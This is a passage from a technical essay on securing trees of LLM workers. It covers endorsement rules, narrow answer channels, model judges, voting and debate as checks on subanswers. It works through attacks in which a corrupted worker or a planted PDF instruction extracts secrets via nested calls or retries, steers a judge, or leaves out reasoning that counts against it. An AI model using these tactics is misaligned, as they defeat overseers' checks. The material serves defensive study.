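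The attack works without parallel execution, and ordinary endorsement rules don't detect it. Jif, for example, lets a trusted method accept calls from untrusted code and raise the integrity of pc on entry, without checking whether another trusted call is still waiting.

Neither work discusses model workers, but the same thing could happen in a reasoning tree. Suppose the firm allows one published answer per year about revenue per employee. Its trusted procedure checks that no answer has gone out, asks W2 for the revenue, endorses the figure, publishes the answer and then records the publication. If W2 can ask its own questions through the same procedure, it can start a second run before returning its figure, then a third inside the second, and so on. Ten nested runs would all pass the check, because none of them would have recorded a publication yet.

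The innermost run finishes first, and W2 uses its answer to choose the revenue figure for the run enclosing it. By the time the outermost run ends, W2 has completed the ten-step search for the headcount. Each revenue figure is public, so every endorsement is transparent.

This risk arises when a worker can call a trusted procedure before an earlier trusted call has finished, and the two calls share records such as a count of releases, a budget or a store of endorsed subanswers. Recursion alone does not create it, so a tree can be any depth if its workers can only return text and split their own questions. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar flaw in programs that store computed results. When a result is missing, the program chooses where to save it, then calls a user's function to compute it. If the function clears the store before returning, the program may save the result in a place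 that no longer exists.

Banning callbacks would prevent these attacks, but it would also stop a worker from asking for clarification or cancelling a question it no longer needs. Cecchetti and colleagues show a safer pattern in Town Crier, a service that delivers outside data to smart contracts. Town Crier marks a request as finished before it calls the user's code, so the user can make new requests but can't collect a refund for the one in progress. The firm could likewise record the publication before asking W2 for the revenue. Any nested run would then fail the check, although a crash in W2 would use up that year's answer.

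The firm could also lock the procedure until the first run ends. Cecchetti and colleagues attach these locks to levels of trust instead of particular programs, and use a type checker to avoid locking where it isn't needed. Locking one parent would not be enough in a tree where several trusted parents share the count of published answers, because W2 could call another parent while the first was still waiting.

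## Limiting what an endorsed subanswer can carry

The rules so far restrict who may endorse a subanswer, when they may do so and which secrets may have influenced it, but not its content. Once the firm endorses W2's revenue figure, the parent trusts it in every later step, whether it is $50 million or $5. A designer can narrow an endorsement by limiting which values it accepts, where the program treats them as trusted, and who may use them and for how long.

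### Trust inside a single branch

Many programs accept outside data only after a test. A website may accept a new password only if the user also supplies the old one, for example. Askarov and Myers formally define a construct for this pattern, checked endorsement, which had appeared informally in a web framework called Swift. Its syntax is

endorse(x) if e then c₁ else c₂

If the condition e is true, the program runs c₁, in which x counts as trusted. If e is false, it runs c₂, in which x keeps its old label. In the embargo example, the service can endorse the request time if it is no later than the present, and otherwise return only old data. The requester can still enter a past time, but can no longer get the new data early by entering a future one.

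The construct also solves an ordering problem that LLMbda has, where endorsing a value inside a branch that tests the same value has no effect. Askarov and Myers's type checker treats x as already trusted while it works out the label of e, then requires a trusted program-counter label for the branch. Any other untrusted variable in e makes the program fail the check. In this example, the attacker controls both u and u′:

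endorse(u) if u = u′ then low := declassify(u < h) else skip

The endorsement covers u, but u′ also affects whether the release happens, so the type checker rejects the program. The same rule would apply to a parent that endorsed W2's revenue figure only if another untrusted worker had found the same figure. The parent would have to endorse both figures, which would show a reviewer that it also relies on the second worker.

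A failed test still gives the attacker some influence. In programs that pass the typing rules, a checked endorsement of one variable is equivalent to two ordinary endorsements, one of the test's result and one of the variable itself inside the successful branch. Suppose the firm endorses the revenue R if it is between $40 million and $60 million, and otherwise postpones its announcement. The PDF's author can force a postponement by writing a figure outside that range, so the designer has to make sure that postponing does no harm.

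A range check doesn't stop the search for the headcount either. It limits the PDF's author to comparing the headcount with numbers from 200 to 300, which leaves 102 possibilities to tell apart: each headcount from 200 to 299, anything lower, and anything higher. Seven runs are enough, because 2⁷ is 128, so the author can still find a true headcount of 250.

### Fixed lists of answers

A stricter test accepts only values from a short list. Choosing one of n answers conveys at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and three bits for a choice among eight categories.

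The type labels in FIDES follow this reasoning, and they let a policy permit the planner to act on an untrusted yes or no. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information each can hold, from true-or-false values to fixed lists to free text. Constrained decoding guarantees the type by restricting the quarantined model's output to a given format.

These labels don't count answers, though. The join of two true-or-false types is still a true-or-false type, so a planner that has read forty untrusted yes-or-no answers gets the same label as one that has read a single answer. It may have taken in 40 bits, but the argument for letting it act assumed one. Garby and colleagues object separately that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that passed in this way was a harmless exception or a real leak.

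In LLMbda, such an exception requires an explicit endorsement. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent asks a quarantined model to sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the agent endorses the category. The email's sender may be able to influence which category the model picks, but can't write the subject line.

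Garby and colleagues enforce the limit with their endorse-then-test wrapper, which compares the endorsed copy with a fixed list of n permitted answers. If the copy is not on the list, the wrapper returns the original, still untrusted value, which any tool that requires trusted input will reject. The list has to be a constant in the program, because a list supplied at runtime could be of any length. They have not yet proved that the wrapper keeps influence within log₂ n bits. The exact bound may be slightly higher, because rejection is also a possible outcome, so the attacker can choose among n + 1.

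In the revenue tree, a fixed list would limit what the outsider can learn about the headcount. Suppose W2 has to round revenue to one of eight figures, from $10 million to $80 million in steps of $10 million. The outsider can then compare the headcount only with 50, 100 and so on up to 400. If the true headcount is 250, they can learn that it is between 250 and 299, but further runs can't narrow that range.

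Limiting the subanswer makes the final answer less accurate. If the true revenue is $51 million, revenue per employee is $204,000, which is above the 2024 figure of $200,000, so the firm should announce "yes". But W2 would have to report $50 million, which gives exactly $200,000, and the firm would announce "no".

### A trusted value for one field

Short lists don't suit file paths, dates or account numbers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that can make such values trusted for a single purpose. CXI checks each field of an agent's tool call separately, just before the call runs.

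Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed software test and proposes to edit a file. The log may show which file failed, but an attacker who can write to the log shouldn't be able to choose the tool, mark the edit as approved or trigger a second attempt. The model can propose a file path from the log, but the path stays untrusted at first. Trusted code puts it into a standard form and checks it against a trusted record of the repository. If the path passes, the code issues a "typed release", which permits that value in one field of the tool call. CXI would reject the same path in a field that specifies a command. Santos-Grueiro calls the trusted code a declassifier, but it performs an endorsement because it raises trust.

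CXI handles free text differently. The agent can copy a line of the log into a comment through an opaque handle, a reference that carries the text without giving it any authority. If another agent later reads the comment and can act on it, the text counts as untrusted again. Text that changes what a system does, such as a database query or a change to source code, is too dangerous to handle this way. Trusted code has to authorize its exact effect, for example one particular change to one particular version of the repository.

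W2 could use both devices, although Santos-Grueiro does not discuss reasoning trees. It would propose its revenue figure for a typed release valid only in the parent's division calculation, and return its explanation behind an opaque handle. The parent's program could then compute the ratio and pass the explanation on without any model reading it.

Requiring the right format is not enough. In Santos-Grueiro's 192 test cases, a system that checked only the format of tool calls let unauthorized actions through every time. CXI blocked them all and still admitted the legitimate calls. The cases were built to test the distinction that CXI enforces, so they show that format checks can miss unauthorized actions but don't measure how often this matters in practice.

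The approach also takes a lot of policy work. Santos-Grueiro's policies cover 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and somebody has to classify every field. The first audit found 18 problems, including approvals given in ordinary language and typed releases with no fixed destination.

### Limits on recipient, use and duration

A typed release limits where a value may go. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that limits declassification further. A person has to approve the exact release before an agent can send highly sensitive data to certain recipients. The approval covers one sender, one recipient, one piece of content and particular versions of the sources, and it expires at a deadline. The agent can use it only once and cannot pass it to another agent. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the data was sent, the system treats the approval as used.

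The release leaves the data's labels unchanged. If the firm published its answer this way, the answer would stay secret inside the system, and publishing it again would need a new approval. A release also cannot make untrusted data trusted, so the firm would still have to endorse W2's figure separately. Zhang acknowledges that the runtime cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

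*MNC* (2026) describes a contract for messages between agents. It specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, an expiry time, where the information may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory. In a meeting-scheduling example, the coordinating agent may learn only whether a time slot is feasible and which slot was selected. The system checks the recipient, purpose and expiry time again whenever an agent reads the information from memory.

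An extension called MNC-L also limits the cumulative risk from earlier messages. Such a limit would cut short the ten-run search for the headcount. If the firm capped the answers at three, the outsider could only narrow the 1,024 possible headcounts to 128.

Both systems apply these limits to the release of private information, but a designer could apply them to endorsement too. The firm could endorse W2's figure for one announcement and let the endorsement expire when the firm publishes its audited accounts. A mistaken endorsement would then affect one announcement instead of every later calculation that used the figure.

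### Short messages in alignment theory

Alignment researchers considered narrow channels for a related reason. In Paul Christiano's amplification proposal, copies of an agent work on a question, and some inputs might corrupt one of them. For example, a person might believe a clever but false argument, or a model might behave badly on an unusual piece of text. "Security amplification" is Christiano's term for the goal of combining such agents into a system that is harder to corrupt.

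William Saunders's 2018 post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes high-bandwidth oversight, where each overseer can read large inputs, from low-bandwidth oversight, where each overseer sees only a small amount of information at a time. A long manipulative argument doesn't fit into a short message. There are also fewer short messages to test, since a worker that receives b bits has only 2ᵇ possible inputs.

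A parent with many workers can still receive a lot of information. If forty workers each choose among eight categories, the parent receives up to 40 × 3 = 120 bits, and no designer could test it on all 2¹²⁰ combinations. If each worker can also decline to answer, the total is about 127 bits.

Adding a level to the tree reduces the number. Suppose the designer divides the workers into eight groups of five and gives each group a middle-level parent that also answers with one of eight categories.

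| Node | Answers it receives | Bits | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root without a middle level | 40 | 120 | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
| Each middle-level parent | 5 | 15 | 32,768 |
| Root with a middle level | 8 | 24 | about 16.8 million |

A designer could test each middle-level parent on every combination, and the root too if it is an ordinary program. If the nodes are models that sample their replies, one test per combination would not be enough.

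These figures leave out what the workers at the bottom read. W2 still reads a whole PDF, and an instruction planted in the PDF could corrupt W2. Restricting W2's answer limits what a corrupted W2 can pass on, but doesn't protect W2 itself. Low-bandwidth oversight is stricter because it limits every node's input, so the tree would also have to split the PDF into small pieces. Splitting it can hide facts that depend on several pieces. For example, if each worker sees only one clause of a contract at a time, the tree will miss a contradiction between two clauses unless another node compares them.

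### Why one bit can be enough

The 120-bit figure measures how much the workers can communicate, not how much harm they can do. If the root concludes that a product is safe only when all forty workers report no fault, one false report reverses the conclusion. If the root takes a majority vote and 25 of the 40 workers say yes, an attacker has to change six votes to reverse the result. If the root ignores the answers, the workers have no influence, even though they still send 120 bits.

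The revenue tree shows the difference too. A revenue figure of up to $1 billion, in whole dollars, can carry about 30 bits. The firm could reduce this to one bit by asking W2 only whether revenue per employee had risen. But whoever corrupted W2 would then control the whole announcement with that bit.

So the designer has to consider how much harm the worst permitted answer would cause, as well as count bits. The designer can reduce that harm by limiting what an answer can authorize. Zhang's runtime includes an optional classifier that chooses its findings from a closed list. A finding can stop an automatic approval or send a request to a person, but it can't grant a permission that the other checks have withheld. An attacker who corrupts the classifier can cause delays or suppress a warning, but still has to get past those other checks. A tree could give a checking worker the same limited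 role.

### What the parent loses

A parent that receives only a category cannot check the reasons behind it. If W2 returns "no", the parent cannot tell whether W2 found a fall in revenue, read the wrong year or followed an instruction in the PDF. When two workers return opposite categories, the parent has little basis for choosing between them. Ought's original proposal relied on written reasoning that a person could inspect, and short answers remove much of that reasoning.

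*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model judges how much detail one agent may pass to another, such as whether a service coordinator may learn the exact time of an appointment. The model is asked to reply with the highest level of detail allowed, at least one reason code and the identifiers of the norms it applied, with no field for free text. A reviewer can look up the norms and decide whether they support the verdict, which a category alone would not allow.

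Reason codes, however, add capacity. Suppose each of the forty workers chooses among eight categories and selects one or more of five reason codes. There are 31 ways to select the codes, so each worker has 8 × 31 = 248 possible replies, or almost eight bits. The total for all forty rises from 120 bits to about 318. The codes also might not reflect the worker's real reasons.

Opaque handles let the system keep a full explanation without showing it to the parent. A person could read it later, or a separate worker could read it and return a short verdict. The parent would still have to act on short answers, and an answer in the correct format can still be false.

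We have only indirect evidence of how much restricting answers reduces their usefulness. When Costa and colleagues turned policy checks off, FIDES's methods for hiding and revealing data reduced utility by 6.3% compared with an ordinary agent. That drop reflects the extra work of using variables and a quarantined model, not the effect of restricting answers.

For LLMbda, the loss depends on the task. Categories and yes-or-no answers fit a short list, but Randori's banking tasks require LLMbda to endorse account numbers and payment amounts, which don't fit one. Garby and colleagues say that their list-based wrapper would reject the endorsements the agent most needs. The loss would probably be similar to the small, uncertain loss they measured when they removed endorsement altogether.

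Santos-Grueiro ran CXI on 400 coding tasks, and it completed 231 safely. In 73 tasks, the system could not parse the model's output, and in 61 it could parse the output but did not authorize the proposed effect. In the remaining 35, the action ran but did not solve the task. The parse failures suggest that strict formats cause some tasks to fail, though models can also produce unusable output when the format is looser.

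APPA has the most encouraging result. Its child branches can return only answers in a fixed form, yet on its designers' own office scenarios it completed almost as many runs as agents with permissive settings. This suggests that restricted answers can work well when the designer knows in advance what the parent will need to ask.

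## Checking whether a subanswer is correct

A subanswer with a clean label and the right format can still be wrong, because the integrity label records what influenced the subanswer, not whether it is true. In the revenue tree, W1 could copy the wrong year's figure from an untampered source, and the revenue figure in W2's unsigned PDF could be correct.

If the firm wants its endorsement to mean that W2's figure is true, it needs evidence about the figure as well as a certifier authorized to approve it. The evidence might be a proof, agreement among repeated answers, a verdict from another model or the result of a debate. Most of these leave some chance of error, and the risk grows as a tree combines more subanswers.

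### Small errors in a large tree

Suppose workers are right 80% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 76 of those pass. The other 20 are wrong, and four of those pass. The firm endorses 80 answers, of which 76 (95%) are right.

That may be good enough for one answer, but if a conclusion needs twenty endorsed answers and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A checker that passes only 2% of wrong answers raises this to 90%. The last two rows of the table show the same checkers on harder questions, which workers get right half the time.

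| Workers right | Wrong answers passed | Endorsed answer right | All twenty right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 36% |
| 80% | 2% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% | 66% |

How far the firm should trust an endorsed answer depends on how often the workers are right as well as on the checker's error rates. If a hostile worker always returns wrong answers, every one the checker endorses is wrong, however accurate the checker is.

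The independence assumption is pessimistic. If errors cluster, for instance because one bad document misleads several workers, more trees will have no errors, and the 36% could in principle rise as high as 95%.

### Retrying until something passes

Asking a worker again after a checker rejects its subanswer gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If the worker cannot answer the question and gives a different wrong answer each time, a checker that passes 2% of wrong answers will accept at least one in fifty independent attempts 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An attacker who controls W2 could exploit this by submitting slightly different revenue figures until one passed.

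Retries don't make endorsed answers less accurate if every question is equally hard, because the first answer to pass is as likely to be right on the tenth attempt as on the first. But real questions vary in difficulty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the worker always gets 80 questions out of 100 right and always gets the other 20 wrong. The right answers soon pass, so most retries go to the 20 it always gets wrong. The table shows the share of endorsed answers that are right, assuming the checker's verdicts on different attempts are independent.

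| Attempts allowed | Checker passes 20% of wrong answers | Checker passes 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 86.3% |

With fifty attempts, the weaker checker is useless, because the endorsed answers are no more accurate than unchecked ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. Retrying could not fix this, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

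Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty one a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when making more attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty for a faulty program was greater than 1, the best number for some models was zero. The models are old, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong answers. A tree should therefore limit the number of attempts and record how many each endorsed subanswer took.

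### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker avoids both problems. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects faulty proofs no matter who wrote them. The firm therefore doesn't have to trust the worker, and a proof that passes after fifty failed attempts is as reliable as one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to their result for this reason.

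However, the kernel verifies the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the statement in the parent's question. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two differ in *Beyond Compilation*. They asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed, but two model judges both rated the meaning as correct in only 131. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and confirmed 54 as translation errors.

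Most of the increase in well-formed translations came from letting the agent read Lean's error messages and try again. Nearly half of the additional translations failed the check on meaning. Lean accepted them, but they no longer stated the original theorems.

Newer models translate much better. When GPT-5.2 graded single attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. This finding calls for some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 took part in the review and so assessed its own work. However, Lean independently proved that in nine pairs of translations that had been graded differently, the two were equivalent.

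Experts make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated and reviewed by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found errors in 11 of the translations. In a larger collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the most common error was misrepresenting the problem. Contributors had merged 511 corrections by October 2026, when the collection held 3,604 statements.

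A misstated claim is often easier to prove than the intended one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an automated prover, "resolved" a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a Lean version that was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed the discrepancy until the system found a trivial proof.

The translation step is riskiest when the worker is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had left out a transpose and multiplied matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean couldn't accept the step as written, so the system silently corrected it. A parent relying on such a system might endorse a worker's wrong answer because Lean had verified the corrected version.

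*h1* (2026) warns that a submission can make the target trivially true by changing a definition the target uses. A hostile worker could also exploit this if it can edit the statement, so the parent should lock the statement and its definitions before sending out the subquestion, and accept only the proof from the worker.

Another test catches some bad statements with little compute. If a question has a single answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test to flag 225 statements, about 6% of those it examined. When the researchers told two model judges that both answers had passed, the judges changed 17 earlier verdicts to "unfaithful".

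In the revenue tree, Lean could prove that $50 million divided by 240 is more than $200,000, but the parent's program can simply do the division. Neither can prove that the firm earned $50 million, because that is a fact about the world, and the evidence for it is in bank receipts and invoices.

Running a program on test cases gives weaker evidence than a proof, because a finite set of tests can expose an error but cannot rule one out. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point and reports three false passes from such tests on 20 mathematical problems, each because the tests had missed the case that mattered.

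### Voting among workers

Most subanswers have no formal proof, but a parent can ask several workers the same question. Paul Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining unreliable copies of an agent into a more reliable whole.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested the idea at an unusual scale. Their system, MAKER, gives each worker one tiny step and samples answers until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and treat all wrong votes as votes for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

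pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For workers that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Lead required (k) | Winning answer right | All twenty right | Average votes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 30% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 73% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 8.3 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To have a 90% chance of getting everything right, a tree with twenty necessary answers needs a lead of four votes, and one with a million needs a lead of twelve. The expected cost of a run is approximately

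c · s · k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one reply, s is the number of steps and v is the share of replies that the system keeps. The term 2p − 1 shrinks to zero as p approaches one half, so voting becomes very expensive when workers are only slightly better than chance.

The formula assumes one step per worker. If each worker takes m steps before voting, two correct workers must match on all m steps, and the cost rises by a further factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At 80% accuracy per step, ten steps per worker cost more than seven times as much as one.

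Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each worker was a call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER accepted an answer only when it led by three votes, and made every move correctly.

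This shows that voting can remove occasional errors from a very long computation. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, it doesn't show that workers can find out how to solve a problem. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and leave insight mostly to future work.

The result also depended on how the errors were distributed. The formulas assume that each vote fails independently and that every step is about equally hard. In an early test of 10,000 steps, each run twice, no step failed both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. MAKER reduced these double errors by discarding very long or badly formatted replies, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

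If workers usually get a particular question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. At 40% accuracy, with a single popular wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to 23%. Reliability amplification therefore works only if a worker would probably answer each question correctly, which an average accuracy of 80% doesn't guarantee.

### Independent samples with shared mistakes

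Workers that cannot copy one another may still share a mistaken belief. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates shared errors from random ones on questions that ask models to estimate a quantity. Subtracting the average error for each question left two workers' errors almost uncorrelated, but the average errors were largely the same from model to model. If the models had erred independently, averaging across them would have divided this bias by 2.8 to 3.9, depending on the data set. It divided the bias by only 1.0 (no improvement) to 1.65.

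Factual questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

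Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A panel of the best available models may therefore share many mistakes.

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates the effect on a vote. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation γ, then n voters are worth about

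n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. A very large panel still gets a question wrong if each member is more likely than not to get it wrong. If 10% of questions are like this, no number of extra votes will bring the error rate below 10%.

A parent can require more than a majority when a false endorsement would do more damage than a false rejection. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. A designer could do the same for subanswers if they have enough questions with known answers to measure how the workers' mistakes overlap.

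Another option is to look at why the workers disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that a system should examine the reasoning behind agents' answers as well as count the answers, because correlated agents can act as an echo chamber. In a large tree, another model will usually have to judge that reasoning.

### How often model judges are wrong

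Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs that a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. The results ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

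The weaker checker in the calculations above has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, about the same as the best of these judges. The checker that passes only 2% of wrong answers would score 96.5%. Newer models probably judge better than the ones Naik and colleagues tested, and subanswers in many trees are easier to check than olympiad proofs. Still, a designer shouldn't assume the 2% figure without measuring it.

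Naik and colleagues found two typical ways for a judge to accept a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, and sometimes it filled in the missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it, much as LeanSide's translator corrected the student's matrices. One of their prompts uses the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

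The wording of the prompt had a large effect. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading made judges reject many correct proofs, which lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues got better results by combining prompts. They ran 12 checks with eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight checks. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three data sets.

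The gain came from varying what the judge looked for. Repeating the same check helps less, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three standard judging methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof and rejected several valid ones. This is a problem for methods like the one in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which multiplies a judge's error rates across repeated queries. The method sends each query in a fresh context to make the verdicts independent, but a fault in the model can still affect every verdict.

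The kind of error a judge makes matters as much as the number of errors, since only false acceptances put wrong answers into the tree. In *SLMJury* (2026), false acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-4o, which almost never accepted faulty code in some tests but rejected more correct code as the prompt became more elaborate. A parent could use such a judge if it can tolerate losing good subanswers, although each rejection also creates pressure to retry.

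High overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on difficult cases. In a classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right about 96% to 97% of the time overall, but only about 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. The lower figure may be the relevant one for a tree, because a tree is likely to check clear subanswers with a program and send ambiguous ones to a judge.

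Workers may also improve faster than their judge. In the study by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations by newer models, and most of its rejections were mistaken. False rejections only waste effort, but a strong adversarial worker would try to get a weaker judge to accept wrong answers.

Planted wrong answers can test a model judge as well as a human reviewer. To be 95% confident that the judge passes no more than 2% of them, the firm would need it to reject 149 in a row, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. But the result would apply only to the kinds of error in the test. *Grading the Graders* describes a security gate that blocked every unauthorized action in its evaluation. When attackers forged 10% of the confirmation records that the gate relied on, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

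The rate of false acceptances can also change during a conversation. If a judge asks follow-up questions, the worker's replies influence what the judge asks next, so a dishonest worker can steer the judge away from the weak point in its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires the limit on false acceptances to hold after every possible dialogue, which a rate measured on isolated questions doesn't establish.

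### Debate and hidden flaws

A second model can help the judge by looking for flaws. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. This has the same structure as a reasoning tree, but the judge only has to check the end of one branch.

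This works if the honest debater can find the false subclaim. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that the debater often can't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. A fast test tells both debaters that x isn't prime, so at least one of these subclaims must be false. But the honest debater would have to factor x to say which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

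Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's role. The prover, Alice, still splits the claims, but the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. The protocol draws true-or-false values from Bob's new probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. If this differs from his earlier estimate and Alice correctly said whether he was too high or too low, she gains and he loses.
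4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they split that in the same way. At the bottom, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

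An honest Alice can win under two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and her argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. (A revision of July 2026 corrected this definition, after new co-authors found that the original one had led to an error in the main theorem.)

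For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies did. Reversing that conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all twenty of its subanswers, any one error can reverse it, so ρ is 20. In a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With two levels, this is 1/64 for the drug example and 1/8,000 for the conclusion with twenty subanswers. The second reward would be hard to detect in training.

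Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. If she uses an unstable argument, the protocol tends to reject it, even when her conclusion is true. This is the safer error when the result is an endorsement, but it excludes careful chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

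The number of subclaims per split, q, also has to be small, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

For certifying a subanswer, the main limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Training with these rewards should push Alice towards answering correctly, but the outcome of any one debate about W2's revenue figure could still be wrong. The theory also assumes that the human judgement at the bottom is correct, so a person who trusts a forged invoice would lead the whole debate to a wrong answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees.

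Experiments with model judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance. These figures don't account for what the judges believed beforehand. When the researchers accounted for those beliefs, they concluded that debate corrected people's mistakes but not those of weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when a critic helps a weak judge check a stronger model's answer. A designer would have to test debate with the judge that the tree uses.

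### Reading the worker's reasoning

If the system keeps a worker's written reasoning, a certifier can check it for mistakes that don't show in a short answer. But the worker may leave out whatever would count against it, and newer models seem better at doing this.

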